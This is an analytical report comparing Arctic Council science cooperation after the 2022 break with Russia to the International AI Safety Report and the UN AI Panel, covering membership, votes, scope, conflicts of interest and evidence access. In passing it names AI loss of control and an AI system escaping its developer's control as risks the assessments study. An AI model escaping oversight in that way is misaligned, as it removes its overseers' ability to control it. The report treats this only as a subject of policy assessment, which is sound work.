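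Hansen-Magnusson and Gehrke argue that the Arctic itself is a boundary object, something that groups define differently but can still work on together. Some researchers draw its border at the Arctic Circle and others at 60° north. AMAP uses a combination of physical, climatic and administrative features, and other Council groups have drawn different boundaries. The larger disagreements are over which problems count as Arctic and who has a say in them.

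Hansen-Magnusson and Gehrke find such negotiation in several places besides the Council, including the Barents Euro-Arctic Council, the Nordic Council and a standing committee of Arctic parliamentarians. They believe these forums can keep Arctic governance going even when the Arctic Council cannot work. It seems plausible that the forums could keep people in contact, but AMAP's assessments also needed laboratories, national data and a review process that all eight states accepted, which a meeting of parliamentarians does not supply. Hansen-Magnusson and Gehrke themselves expect that spreading the work across other forums would take power from some groups, above all the Indigenous organisations, whose special position as Permanent Participants exists only in the Arctic Council.

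## What the break with Russia did to the working groups

On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the seven other members of the Arctic Council announced a pause in their participation. Russia, which held the chair at the time, remained a member. The members have since resumed the expert work at a slower pace, with official meetings held only by video, but they have not resumed the regular meetings of ministers and Senior Arctic Officials that used to direct it.

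### The steps since March 2022

| Date | What the members allowed | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2022 | Nothing involving the seven | All joint meetings and projects |
| June 2022 | Projects without Russian participation | Projects with Russia, and all official meetings |
| 11 May 2023 | One virtual meeting of all eight, to pass the chair to Norway | Working group activity with Russia |
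| 29 August 2023 | Working group decisions in writing, with Russia | Working group meetings, even by video |
| February 2024 | Virtual meetings of working groups, project teams and expert groups | Meetings in person, and regular meetings of officials and ministers |
| 12 May 2025 | Work plans with 41 projects, under a Danish chair | The same |
| By June 2026 | Small consultations that mix states, working groups and Permanent Participants | The same |

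More than 130 activities stopped in March 2022, according to a journalist's account for ICWA, an American institute that sends writers abroad. The Permanent Participants said the seven governments had not consulted them.

The projects that restarted in June came from a work plan that all eight states had approved in 2021, as the seven noted in their *Joint statement on the limited resumption of Arctic Council cooperation* (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland). The seven could therefore work without Russia and still say they were carrying out what Russia had agreed to. *Revitalizing the Arctic Council* (Balton and Haig 2026) puts these projects at roughly 60 percent of the total, citing a US government op-ed. That figure counts projects and does not show how much of each one survived. Many of the projects were hard to carry out without Russia, the largest country in the region.

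Norway became chair in May 2023 after confidential talks with Moscow. The Arctic Council (2023) issued a modest statement the same day that carried the 2021 work plans forward to 2025 and approved budgets for the Council's secretariat and the Indigenous Peoples' Secretariat.

Accounts differ on when the working groups restarted with Russia. Balton and Haig say September 2023, but *Projects and programs*, from the Council's wildlife group, CAFF, dates the consensus to 29 August. Morten Høglund, the Norwegian who then chaired the Senior Arctic Officials, gives the same date in Radio Canada International's *Arctic Council charting way forward to resume work says Norwegian SAO* (2023). The news spread in September, which probably explains the difference. Høglund said the groups could also propose new projects. Six months later, however, Jennifer Spence and Hannah Chenok explained in the Belfer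 Center's *The Future of Arctic Council Innovation* that in practice only projects from before the pause could go ahead, because new ones needed approval from officials who were not meeting.

Russia announced on 14 February 2024 that it was suspending its annual payments until "real work" resumed with all members. (Balton and Haig date this to 2022, but reports from the time agree on 2024.) Two weeks later all eight states agreed to virtual meetings. Norway had already sent the members a proposal for more efficient working methods, according to High North News' *The Arctic Council With New Decisive Step Forward*, so the suspension may not have prompted the agreement.

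The work plans of May 2025 included the first new projects since the invasion. Kenneth Høegh, the Greenlander who now chairs the Senior Arctic Officials, meets the members separately because they can't all sit together (Thorsson, 2026, *Kenneth Høegh's mission to keep the Arctic talking*). By June 2026 his team had finished three consultations, which brought diplomats, Indigenous representatives and working groups into joint discussions for the first time since 2022 (Arctic Portal, *Arctic Council tests new consultation model to strengthen cooperation amid ongoing challenges*).

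Russia's foreign ministry still called the cooperation "frozen" in September 2026. Vladislav Maslennikov, who heads its department for European issues, told a Russian state outlet that expert bodies were meeting only remotely and that Moscow wanted the Arctic Council's full work restored (Sputnik, *West's Actions Seriously Harm Arctic Council*, 2026). On 5 December Irina Strelnikova, an Arctic specialist at Russia's Higher School of Economics, said that substantive dialogue was unlikely to restart soon and that this was not Russia's fault (Sputnik, *专家：北极理事会框架内目前不大可能开展全面对话*, 2026, in Chinese). Danish officials dispute the blame but describe the same situation.

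### What the loss of Russian stations did to the evidence

AMAP relied on national monitoring and had no network of its own. In *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change*, López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues (2024) estimated how the loss of Russian field stations affects the overall picture of Arctic change. They studied INTERACT, the largest network of research stations in the far north, which has 94 stations, 21 of them in Russia. Their analysis covered 60 stations north of 59°N, 17 of them Russian.

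No one has ground measurements for the whole Arctic, so López-Blanco and colleagues took conditions in 2016–2020 from eight climate models used in the IPCC's latest assessment. They checked whether the squares of each model's map that contain a station resembled Arctic land in general, first with the Russian stations and then without them.

Their main measure of bias is called D. Let F_s(x) be the share of stations where some quantity, such as temperature, is at or below x, and let F_a(x) be the same share for Arctic land as a whole. D is the largest gap between the two at any value of x:

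D = max |F_s(x) − F_a(x)|

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of stations but 65 percent of Arctic land have an average temperature of −6 °C or lower. The gap at −6 °C is 0.25, so D is at least 0.25. Stations that matched the region perfectly would have a D of 0.

The medians are easier to picture. These are the modelled figures for all eight variables:

| Median | Arctic land | All 60 stations | Without the 17 Russian ones |
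|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature (°C) | −7.7 | −5.3 | −4.6 |
| Precipitation (mm a year) | 490 | 588 | 625 |
| Snow depth (cm) | 28 | 30 | 33 |
| Soil moisture (%) | 32.8 | 31.6 | 30.0 |
| Carbon in vegetation (kg per m²) | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Carbon in soil (kg per m²) | 9.5 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Net carbon uptake by plants (g per m²) | 46 | 49 | 20 |
| Carbon released by soil organisms (g per m²) | 44 | 47 | 21 |

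Much of the bias is older than the war. The typical station was already 2.4 °C too warm with Russia included, because researchers had built stations in the milder and wetter parts of the Arctic. Without Russia it is 3.1 °C too warm. Most of the gap in soil carbon is old too. But for plant uptake and release from the soil, shown in the last two rows, the network came within 8 percent of the Arctic median with the Russian stations and falls to less than half of it without them. The exclusion removes about half of the stations in the northern forest zone and leaves none to represent the Siberian taiga.

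For scale, López-Blanco and colleagues also calculated D between today's Arctic and the Arctic projected for 2096–2100 under very high emissions. For precipitation and vegetation, the bias added by losing Russia's stations was about as large as the change projected over almost 80 years. The study compares only the size of these two differences, and it tests where stations stand, not how well climate models predict. Rolf Rødven, who runs AMAP's secretariat, therefore overstated the result when he said in High North News' *Believes the Arctic Council Will Survive* that without Russian data on vegetation, climate models are "set back 80 years in time".

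It has other limits. A single model square can be hundreds of kilometres across, while conditions around a real station vary over much shorter distances. Stations also differ in what they measure and how. López-Blanco and colleagues therefore describe their result as potential representativeness and can't say whether the true bias is larger or smaller.

Permafrost, the frozen ground that releases carbon dioxide and methane as it thaws, is probably the most serious gap. Russia has two-thirds of the northern permafrost area, and Schuur, Pallandt and Göckede (2024) write that emissions from thawing are expected to speed up future climate change by 10 to 20 percent. bne IntelliNews' *Permafrost thaw accelerating climate change, studies warn* reports that researchers lost 27 key monitoring sites in Russia because of the break. Some planned improvements also never happened. In Mongabay's *Freeze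 on Russian collaboration disrupts urgently needed permafrost data flow* (2024), Sue Natali recalls that the project she leads, to put ten new carbon-measuring towers in poorly covered places, had at least three ready for Russia and was about to send equipment and sign a contract when the war began.

Satellites make up for part of the loss. But those that track greenhouse gases depend on sunlight, which is scarce at high latitudes for much of the year. Scientists must also use models to infer emissions from the ground based on the satellite readings.

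The break also sped up a decline in collaboration that had begun earlier. Rees and Büntgen (2024), in *Russian dilemma for global arctic science*, found that Russian scientists published more and more on the Arctic between 2010 and 2020 while their rate of co-authorship with other countries fell. After the invasion, Western institutions mostly could not work with Russian ones, sanctions cut off equipment, and some Russian scientists probably became afraid to be seen with colleagues from "unfriendly" countries. Even data that Russia releases may be hard to use if nobody can ask how a team calibrated its instruments. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark still had no access to the Russian stations in 2026.

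### Slower assessments, harder meetings and less money

According to ICWA, AMAP did not publish its first report since the invasion until early 2025, and the data were incomplete. Rødven counts three reports that spring, on climate change, microplastics and radioactivity. Norwegian, Russian and American researchers wrote the radioactivity report together and agreed on its text at what he calls a virtual roundtable. Radioactivity is among the AMAP subjects closest to military matters, so a subject's sensitivity alone cannot explain where cooperation failed.

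Written procedure had been a poor substitute for meetings. Høglund called it very cumbersome. It was worst for the Permanent Participants, which have few permanent staff. Spence and Chenok write that these groups had to read large amounts of material at short notice to work out what was up for decision, with little or no chance to discuss it.

Video meetings helped, but they are awkward to hold across the Arctic. Its time zones span the globe, so a call of more than a few hours keeps somebody up at night, and participants in remote communities often have weak connections. Observer states and organisations used to take an active part in the groups' meetings and talk to delegates in the breaks, but they can do very little by video. Working group officials told Balton and Haig that progress on projects was uneven and often slow.

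The diplomats known as Senior Arctic Officials used to meet two or three times a year to hear from the working groups, settle problems and discuss new ideas. The chair and the groups' own leaders now have to do most of that themselves. Cuts to the secretariat's budget have also weakened contact with observers. Balton and Haig call Russia's missing payments modest, but do not say how much of the shortfall comes from them. Russian money for environmental clean-ups is frozen in a fund that the Council has largely stopped using.

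Russia can still obstruct new work. In 2025 it blocked a workshop on search and rescue and disaster relief, although other members supported it and the Netherlands, an observer, had offered to host. The subject was harmless and well within the Council's remit. Balton and Haig read the refusal as a signal that the others should not take Russian cooperation for granted.

### Strain from the United States

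The Western members of the Arctic Council had begun to disagree among themselves before the invasion. At the ministers' meeting in Rovaniemi, Finland, in May 2019, the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, refused to sign a joint declaration that named climate change as a priority, and the meeting became the first of its kind to end without one. Finland, which held the chair, instead issued a statement in its own name that listed the Council's achievements and the next chair's priorities.

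In May 2025, as Norway handed the Arctic Council chair to Denmark, the second Trump administration objected to any direct mention of "climate change" in the closing document. The objection evidently did not stop the experts from using the term, since AMAP published its climate report that spring. It could still affect their work over time, because a government that won't let ministers name a subject may be unwilling to commission more research on it.

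President Trump's claims on Greenland and Canada have weakened trust among the seven governments that had acted together against Russia. He has said that the United States should acquire Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, and that Canada should become the 51st state. These claims fall far short of an invasion, but in 2022 Washington had joined Denmark and Canada in condemning Russia for violating another country's territorial integrity.

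The Council has avoided discussing Greenland. When Thorsson asked Høegh whether American designs on his homeland affected him personally, he replied only that he does not handle bilateral issues between Arctic states. A Danish colleague added that the United States, Denmark and Greenland were discussing the island's status in a separate, confidential process. Thorsson thinks this restraint keeps the members participating but makes the Council less relevant to the pressures the region now faces.

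### Why the Council survived

Balton and Haig point out that, under the Council's consensus rule, the seven could not formally expel Russia without its consent. The rule explains why Russia still has a seat, but it doesn't explain why the seat is still worth having, since the seven could have stayed away and no treaty bound them to remain. Spence and Chenok count the lack of a treaty as an advantage because it let the members improvise new ways of working. Russia was also free to leave. In September 2023 it withdrew from the Barents Euro-Arctic Council, a similar regional forum, a few weeks after agreeing to restart the Arctic Council's working groups.

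Many people credit Norway. Its foreign ministry had made keeping all eight states in the Council a main goal of its term. The agreements of August 2023 and February 2024 both came about under Høglund, who had to consult each state, Permanent Participant and working group separately. Svein Vigeland Rottem, a Norwegian specialist on the Council, called the 2023 handover "a diplomatic masterpiece". Norway shares a border and fishing grounds with Russia and had kept up practical dealings with Moscow through the Cold War. Denmark has no such history with Russia, yet the Council has kept going under its chairship, which suggests that Norway's contacts mattered more for restarting the work than for keeping it going. Those contacts also could have achieved little if Russia had wanted the Council to fail.

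The Permanent Participants are a weaker explanation for the working groups' survival. Balton and Haig call these Indigenous representatives the Council's "glue and institutional memory", and Høegh contrasts them with diplomats, "seasonal birds" who move on after three or four years. Their experience must have made it easier to pick up old projects. But nobody consulted them about the pause, and they could not prevent it. When work with Russia first resumed, its form made it harder for them to take part. One Sámi politician told ICWA that having a seat at the table "doesn't mean we have a voice".

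The expert work seems to have done more, because every government had some use for it and so had a reason to come back. The emergencies working group runs communication exercises once or twice a year that connect rescue centres and oil-spill responders in all eight countries, including Russia. Elana Wilson Rowe, a Norwegian political scientist, argues that international organisations last when they serve interests of this kind, and Spence says the Council survived because experts kept to practical matters that governments could treat as non-political. Even so, the experts stopped work in March 2022 along with everyone else, and they resumed only as far as governments allowed.

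Both sides also lacked a better option, since no other body brings together all eight states and the Indigenous organisations with such a broad remit. Maslennikov said in September 2026 that Moscow had no wish to replace the Council, according to Sputnik's *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026), and Høglund said in 2025 that no member had announced that it wanted to leave. Russian officials have also said that they will stay only as long as the Council is useful to them. Nobody can cleanly separate these causes with only one Council and one crisis to study, but the order of events is consistent with shared interests keeping the members from leaving and Norway finding terms on which they could work.

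### The dispute over meeting in person

Balton and Haig want each working group to meet in person at least once before Denmark's term ends in 2027. They present this as serving the West's own interests rather than as a favour to Russia. They argue that the ban is stricter than what the same governments accept elsewhere. Western and Russian officials attend meetings together in person at the UN and the International Maritime Organization. The ten parties to an agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, including Russia, have held an in-person conference every year since it took effect in 2021. If full meetings are too contentious, Balton and Haig suggest that the groups meet alongside other bodies' conferences, or that their smaller expert teams meet if the rules allow it.

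Western governments have so far refused. They see any further relaxation as a concession and a step towards normal relations, which would undermine their effort to isolate Russia while it wages war on Ukraine. Torsten Kjølby Nielsen, Denmark's Senior Arctic Official, told Thorsson that nobody could expect a normally functioning Council "without a satisfactory solution to the war in Ukraine". Western governments also disagree with one another over how much contact to allow.

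The comparison with the fisheries agreement shows that the governments are inconsistent. But they could reply that the Arctic Council is the region's best-known forum, so a photograph of Russian and Western delegates together there would matter more politically than one from a fisheries conference. Meeting at the level of experts, without ministers or flags, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

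Meetings in person would probably speed up projects, bring observers back and rebuild working relationships, which Rees and Büntgen warn decay quickly if neglected. But they would not by themselves restore data from the 17 Russian stations, because sanctions and bans on cooperation between institutions would still be in force. Russia also wants the political meetings back, so a few expert meetings might not persuade it to resume its payments.

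## Who sits on the AI assessments and what they may study

The eight Arctic states had cooperated for three decades, under rules they had all accepted, before the break in 2022. The AI assessments have no such history. By mid-February 2026, the AI Safety Report had only two full editions and the UN AI Panel had not yet met, but the United States had already declined to back the report and voted against the panel.

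### The AI Safety Report

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, the UK led 28 countries and the European Union (EU) in launching an international report on the safety of advanced AI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The UK chose Bengio to chair it. He is a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the project's original name, give the chair ultimate responsibility for the report and the final say on decisions. He picks the writers, who may not recommend policies.

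Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each of the 30 countries invited to the Bletchley summit could nominate one person, as could the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Russia was not invited. The nominees help shape the report's scope and comment on drafts, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute, but the writers decide what to do with the comments.

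Many nominees are serving officials. In July 2025, the membership list for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* included France's national AI coordinator, a director general from Türkiye's industry ministry and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony. Nominees are supposed to advise Bengio and promote the findings in their own countries.

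The writers come from a narrower group. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 of them. Nine are at American universities, and one works for a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI. Two of the 24 senior advisers are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft supplied reviewers, but none of China's leading AI developers did. A Chinese official could point to these affiliations to dismiss the report as Western, although China kept its place on the advisory panel.

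An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. In October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced a short update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, because the field was moving too fast for a single yearly report. A second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026.

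### The American decision of 2026

For that edition, 29 countries nominated someone to the advisory panel, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States was not among them. Bengio said US officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment, so the government gave no public reason at the time.

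The United States may have declined to sign because it disliked something in the text, or because it was withdrawing from international bodies in general, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization (WHO) the month before. The second explanation seems more likely. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so signing would have committed the United States to very little. The American vote at the UN nine days later also supports this explanation. Officials could also have objected to the subject, since a report about the risks of AI is useful to people who want to regulate AI.

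The report lost little American expertise because the universities and companies stayed, but it lost the one person whose job was to take the findings back to the US government.

### How the UN AI Panel came about

A temporary advisory body convened by UN Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023 first proposed the UN AI Panel. Governments took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement, and the General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The United States did not ask for a vote on the resolution, though it did ask for one that day on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records.

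The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a panel of 40 members who serve for three years "in their personal capacity", not as representatives of a government or an employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and write a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it.

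Several of these rules became stricter during the negotiations. The United Nations' June 2025 draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests and did not limit how many members could come from one country.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to the open call that autumn, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres later explained that the UN's technology office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO had reviewed the candidates. He sent the Assembly a list of 40. Under the resolution, he had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, but the official biographies do not show which members were among them.

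### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States asked for a vote on Guterres's list, which would normally have passed without one. The Assembly appointed all 40 members together by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Ukraine and Tunisia abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the speeches, which show what each objector wanted.

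The American delegate called the panel and the yearly government meeting that receives its report a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. This was wrong as a description of the panel's powers, since it cannot regulate anything, but more reasonable as a prediction, because governments created the panel to inform their talks on AI governance, and findings about danger tend to strengthen the case for rules. The panel had not yet written anything, so better science could not have won the United States over.

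Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate expressed "serious reservations" about him, saying he had close ties to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Neznamov is managing director of "human-centric AI" at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. He therefore holds a senior post at the bank but does not run it, though the conflict of interest that worried Ukraine is still clear. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote against him without withholding support from all 40 members.

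### The argument over a link to governments

The panel's designers had already disagreed about how closely to tie it to governments. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries, he says, "fervently opposed" any channel that governments might use to influence the panel.

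The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) proposed an alternative design, with an advisory council that could review the annual report and add footnotes to it. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels go further by having an assembly of all member states set the rules and help choose the questions.

Both sides had a point. Rich countries have experts and companies to make their concerns heard, while a government without them may be able to raise a question only through the UN. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. But a governing council that worked by consensus would have let a single hostile state hold up the work, as Russia did with a harmless Arctic workshop in 2025.

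The richer countries mostly got what they wanted. No body of governments directs the panel, though its co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear its views. Once states had adopted the resolution, the only formal decision left to them was appointing the members, at least until they review the panel's future in 2027. The disputes over the panel's existence and over a Russian banker therefore ended up in the same vote, which was probably unintended.

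Oweke adds that governments could not agree on working rules either and left the 40 experts to write their own. On the day of the vote, the British delegate asked the experts to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

### Safety, or everything about AI

| | AI Safety Report (2026 edition) | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints |
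| Role of governments | Nominees advise on scope and drafts | Appoint members, hear updates |
| United States | No nominee | Two members, but a vote against |
| China | One nominee | Two members |
| Russia | No nominee | One member |
| Subject | Abilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Military AI | No chapter on it | Outside the mandate |

The AI Safety Report has always dealt with general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of task. In 2026 Bengio and his co-writers narrowed its scope further to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly to make the report complement the UN AI Panel. They kept cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control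 and effects on jobs.

A narrow scope suits governments that have frontier AI developers to supervise. Most governments have none, and their delegates asked for a broader one. China wanted the UN AI Panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and skills) as a "core issue", and Iran said developing countries must be heard. The panel's first report, published on 1 July 2026, accordingly includes findings on crop forecasting, child safety and the thousands of languages that AI models handle badly.

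Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel's report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and treats the everyday harms of existing systems much more thinly. They suspect this reflects the research interests of the panel's best-known members. The charge of neglect seems too strong, since the report also gives a good deal of space to everyday harms. But the panel did not explain how it ranked its topics, so outsiders cannot check whether the members' interests decided the order.

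The two assessments also share people. In March 2026 the UN AI Panel's members elected Bengio as co-chair, together with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Two senior advisers to the AI Safety Report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel, as does Balaraman Ravindran, whom India had nominated to the Expert Advisory Panel. The overlap probably helps the two bodies avoid duplicating work, but it also makes agreement between them weaker confirmation than it looks. A government that distrusts Bengio, who is well known for his warnings about AI, also has a reason to distrust both.

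### Leaving out military AI

Resolution 79/325 limits the panel to "the non-military domain". In the June draft that still lacked a nationality limit, the phrase described only the Global Digital Compact. The third draft applied it to the resolution itself, and the fourth, dated 17 July, applied it to the panel's activities. The General Assembly kept that wording.

The panel then read the limit broadly. Its July report left out military applications and autonomous weapons, as it had to. It also left out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where that touches the military domain, although the resolution does not mention chemistry or biology. The report covers the subject in little more than a paragraph about non-state actors, in a list of questions on which the evidence is too thin. There the panel states that AI is lowering the expertise people need to develop and use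 engineered pathogens, and that the size of the danger is poorly understood.

Bengio and colleagues spend about seven pages of the 2026 AI Safety Report on biological and chemical risks. They report, for example, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A government that relied only on the UN report would not learn this.

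The exclusion may not explain the whole gap, since the panel had only about three months to write and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. But the panel applied the exclusion unevenly. Finding flaws in software is as useful to an army as to a criminal, yet the July report includes a detailed case study of how Anthropic's Mythos model found decades-old flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

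An assessment for military rivals can arguably leave out military AI, even though it is what they fear most. The Arctic Council's ban on military matters let Russians and Americans keep studying pollution together through several crises. States would probably not have created the UN AI Panel by consensus if it could examine their weapons. The panel would also have examined them poorly, because it reviews published research and the important facts about military AI are secret. Its members would have had to rely on leaks and on each side's claims about the other. A civilian panel can still study dangers that both Washington and Beijing want to avoid, such as a terrorist group making a pathogen or an AI system escaping its developer's control.

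The UN discusses military AI in a separate process, which began with a General Assembly resolution in 2024 and led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, according to Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026). Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that participants in Geneva warned that AI could speed up combat decisions until a conflict escalated by accident, and that some raised the danger of connecting it to the command of nuclear weapons. The UN AI Panel is not allowed to examine these risks. The Geneva meeting was for exchanging views, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, considers many such talks still exploratory. The process does not give governments a regular scientific assessment of military AI.

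Civilian AI is also hard to separate from military AI, a problem that assessments of mercury in the Arctic never had, because armed forces can adapt the same general-purpose models that companies sell to the public. Tucker and colleagues note that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. A government that controls commercial models in this way is unlikely to see an assessment of them as harmless just because it leaves out weapons. The American delegate had made this point in February when she spoke of strategic competition. Excluding military uses was supposed to make the panel acceptable to rivals, but it did not persuade the United States, which leads in AI.

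On balance, the exclusion makes sense for weapons programmes and battlefield use, where the panel could learn little and would offend governments. It makes less sense for abilities that civilian models already have. A commercial chatbot's ability to guide a novice through making a toxin is the same whether the novice works for a terrorist group or an army. The panel could study these abilities without a new resolution. The AI Safety Report already covers cyberattacks by state-linked groups and biological weapons, and China has continued to nominate an expert to it. An assessment with these limits would still be of little use to two governments negotiating over autonomous weapons or nuclear command, which would need another source of shared facts.

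### Experts in a "personal capacity"

Every member of the UN AI Panel has the status of a UN "expert on mission" and has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. An honest member can cite this promise as a reason to refuse instructions. But it doesn't bind the member's government or employer, and it does little to prevent influence that doesn't take the form of instructions.

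Ties to states are common on the panel, and not only among members from Russia and China. Japan's Yutaka Matsuo chairs a committee on AI strategy under the Cabinet Office, and Australia's Qinghua Lu works for the national science agency. One of the two Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud business and directs Zhejiang Lab. In its biography of the other, Haitao Song, the UN praises his work on "high-level policy-making" but names no employer. Fudan University's *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) identifies him as president of the Shanghai Institute of AI. A rule against government ties would have excluded many people who understand how states use AI, so the panel has to manage such ties, which it can do only if people know about them.

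A suspicious government can learn less from the limit of two members per nationality than it might expect, because some members work outside their own countries. The Iranian member teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, the Senegalese and Latvian members are both at Princeton, and the Italian is chief scientist at the American software company Salesforce. According to the official biographies, at least 11 of the 40 members have posts at American universities or companies, though only two are US nationals. Only the two Chinese nationals appear to work for Chinese institutions. Beijing could therefore object that more members work for American institutions than for Chinese ones. Washington could reply that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, against 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else, yet the United States has no more seats than Germany.

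Companies raise a similar problem. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, judging by the members' biographies). He notes that some such firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. His count leaves out Neznamov at Sberbank, several members who run or helped to found smaller companies, and any professors whose research depends on industry money, which Oweke says funds much of the field. But private companies made 91 percent of the notable models of 2025, and a panel without anyone from industry would know much less about how companies build and test their models.

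Candidates had to declare their financial, professional and personal interests when they applied, and members must keep the declarations up to date. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish them, and Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the July report. They compare how three other bodies handle declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database, the WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the climate panel has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues want the UN AI Panel to follow the European Medicines Agency. One of Tucker's co-authors, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that proposed the UN AI Panel. They also stress that missing declarations are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

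Publishing conflict-of-interest disclosures would help most with company ties, because shares and consulting fees are easy to list. It would help less with the influence of rival states, because a researcher whose laboratory, travel permission or family's safety depends on a government may avoid an awkward finding without being ordered to, and disclosure forms don't cover that kind of pressure. The AI Safety Report addresses this problem by having officials advise under their own titles while others write the text. The UN AI Panel has no such separation, since all 40 members are authors.

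It could at least show which members governments had nominated, and keep members from drafting passages about their own employers. The July report has a page on open AI models that mentions Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat, and a current employee of each company sits on the panel. A fair history of open models might include all three, but without a published rule on when members must step aside, readers cannot tell whether those employees helped write the page.

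## Getting evidence that companies and rival states control

A panel with no company employees would still depend on companies for many of its facts. The AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel review existing research and run no tests of their own, and a few companies and two governments control much of what outsiders can measure about AI. A break with one government can remove evidence, as it did in the Arctic, where the scientific record lost data from that government's stations.

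### Who makes the evidence and who can withhold it

How freely outsiders can test a model depends heavily on whether the developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model and test it at will. A closed model runs only where its developer allows, so outsiders test it on the developer's terms. Many of the tests use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models.

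| Evidence | Who usually produces it | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Universities, non-profits, company laboratories | Employers, and governments that classify the work |
| Developers' reports on their own models | The developer | The developer, except where the law requires disclosure |
| Benchmark scores | Academics, companies, government institutes | The owner of the questions, or the developer of a closed model |
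| Government tests | State institutes, often by agreement with the developer | The institute, its government, and the developer before release |
| Incident reports | Developers, victims, journalists | Whoever caused or suffered the incident |

The UN AI Panel reported in July 2026 that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, and the OECD and MIT keep incident databases. But there is no common standard for analysing AI use without exposing users' private data, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn how people use it after downloading it.

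The United States and China produce most of the notable AI models and have most of the computing power. In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent, and all other countries had 10 percent. If both governments denied assessors access to their countries' developers, an international assessment would have little first-hand evidence about the most capable systems.

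Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for warning against developers' self-assessment and then relying on it. They say its claims about what AI can do depend heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them, including benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly AI agents are mastering longer tasks. They argue that because the panel calls such evidence a structural weakness, it should state how it corrects for that weakness.

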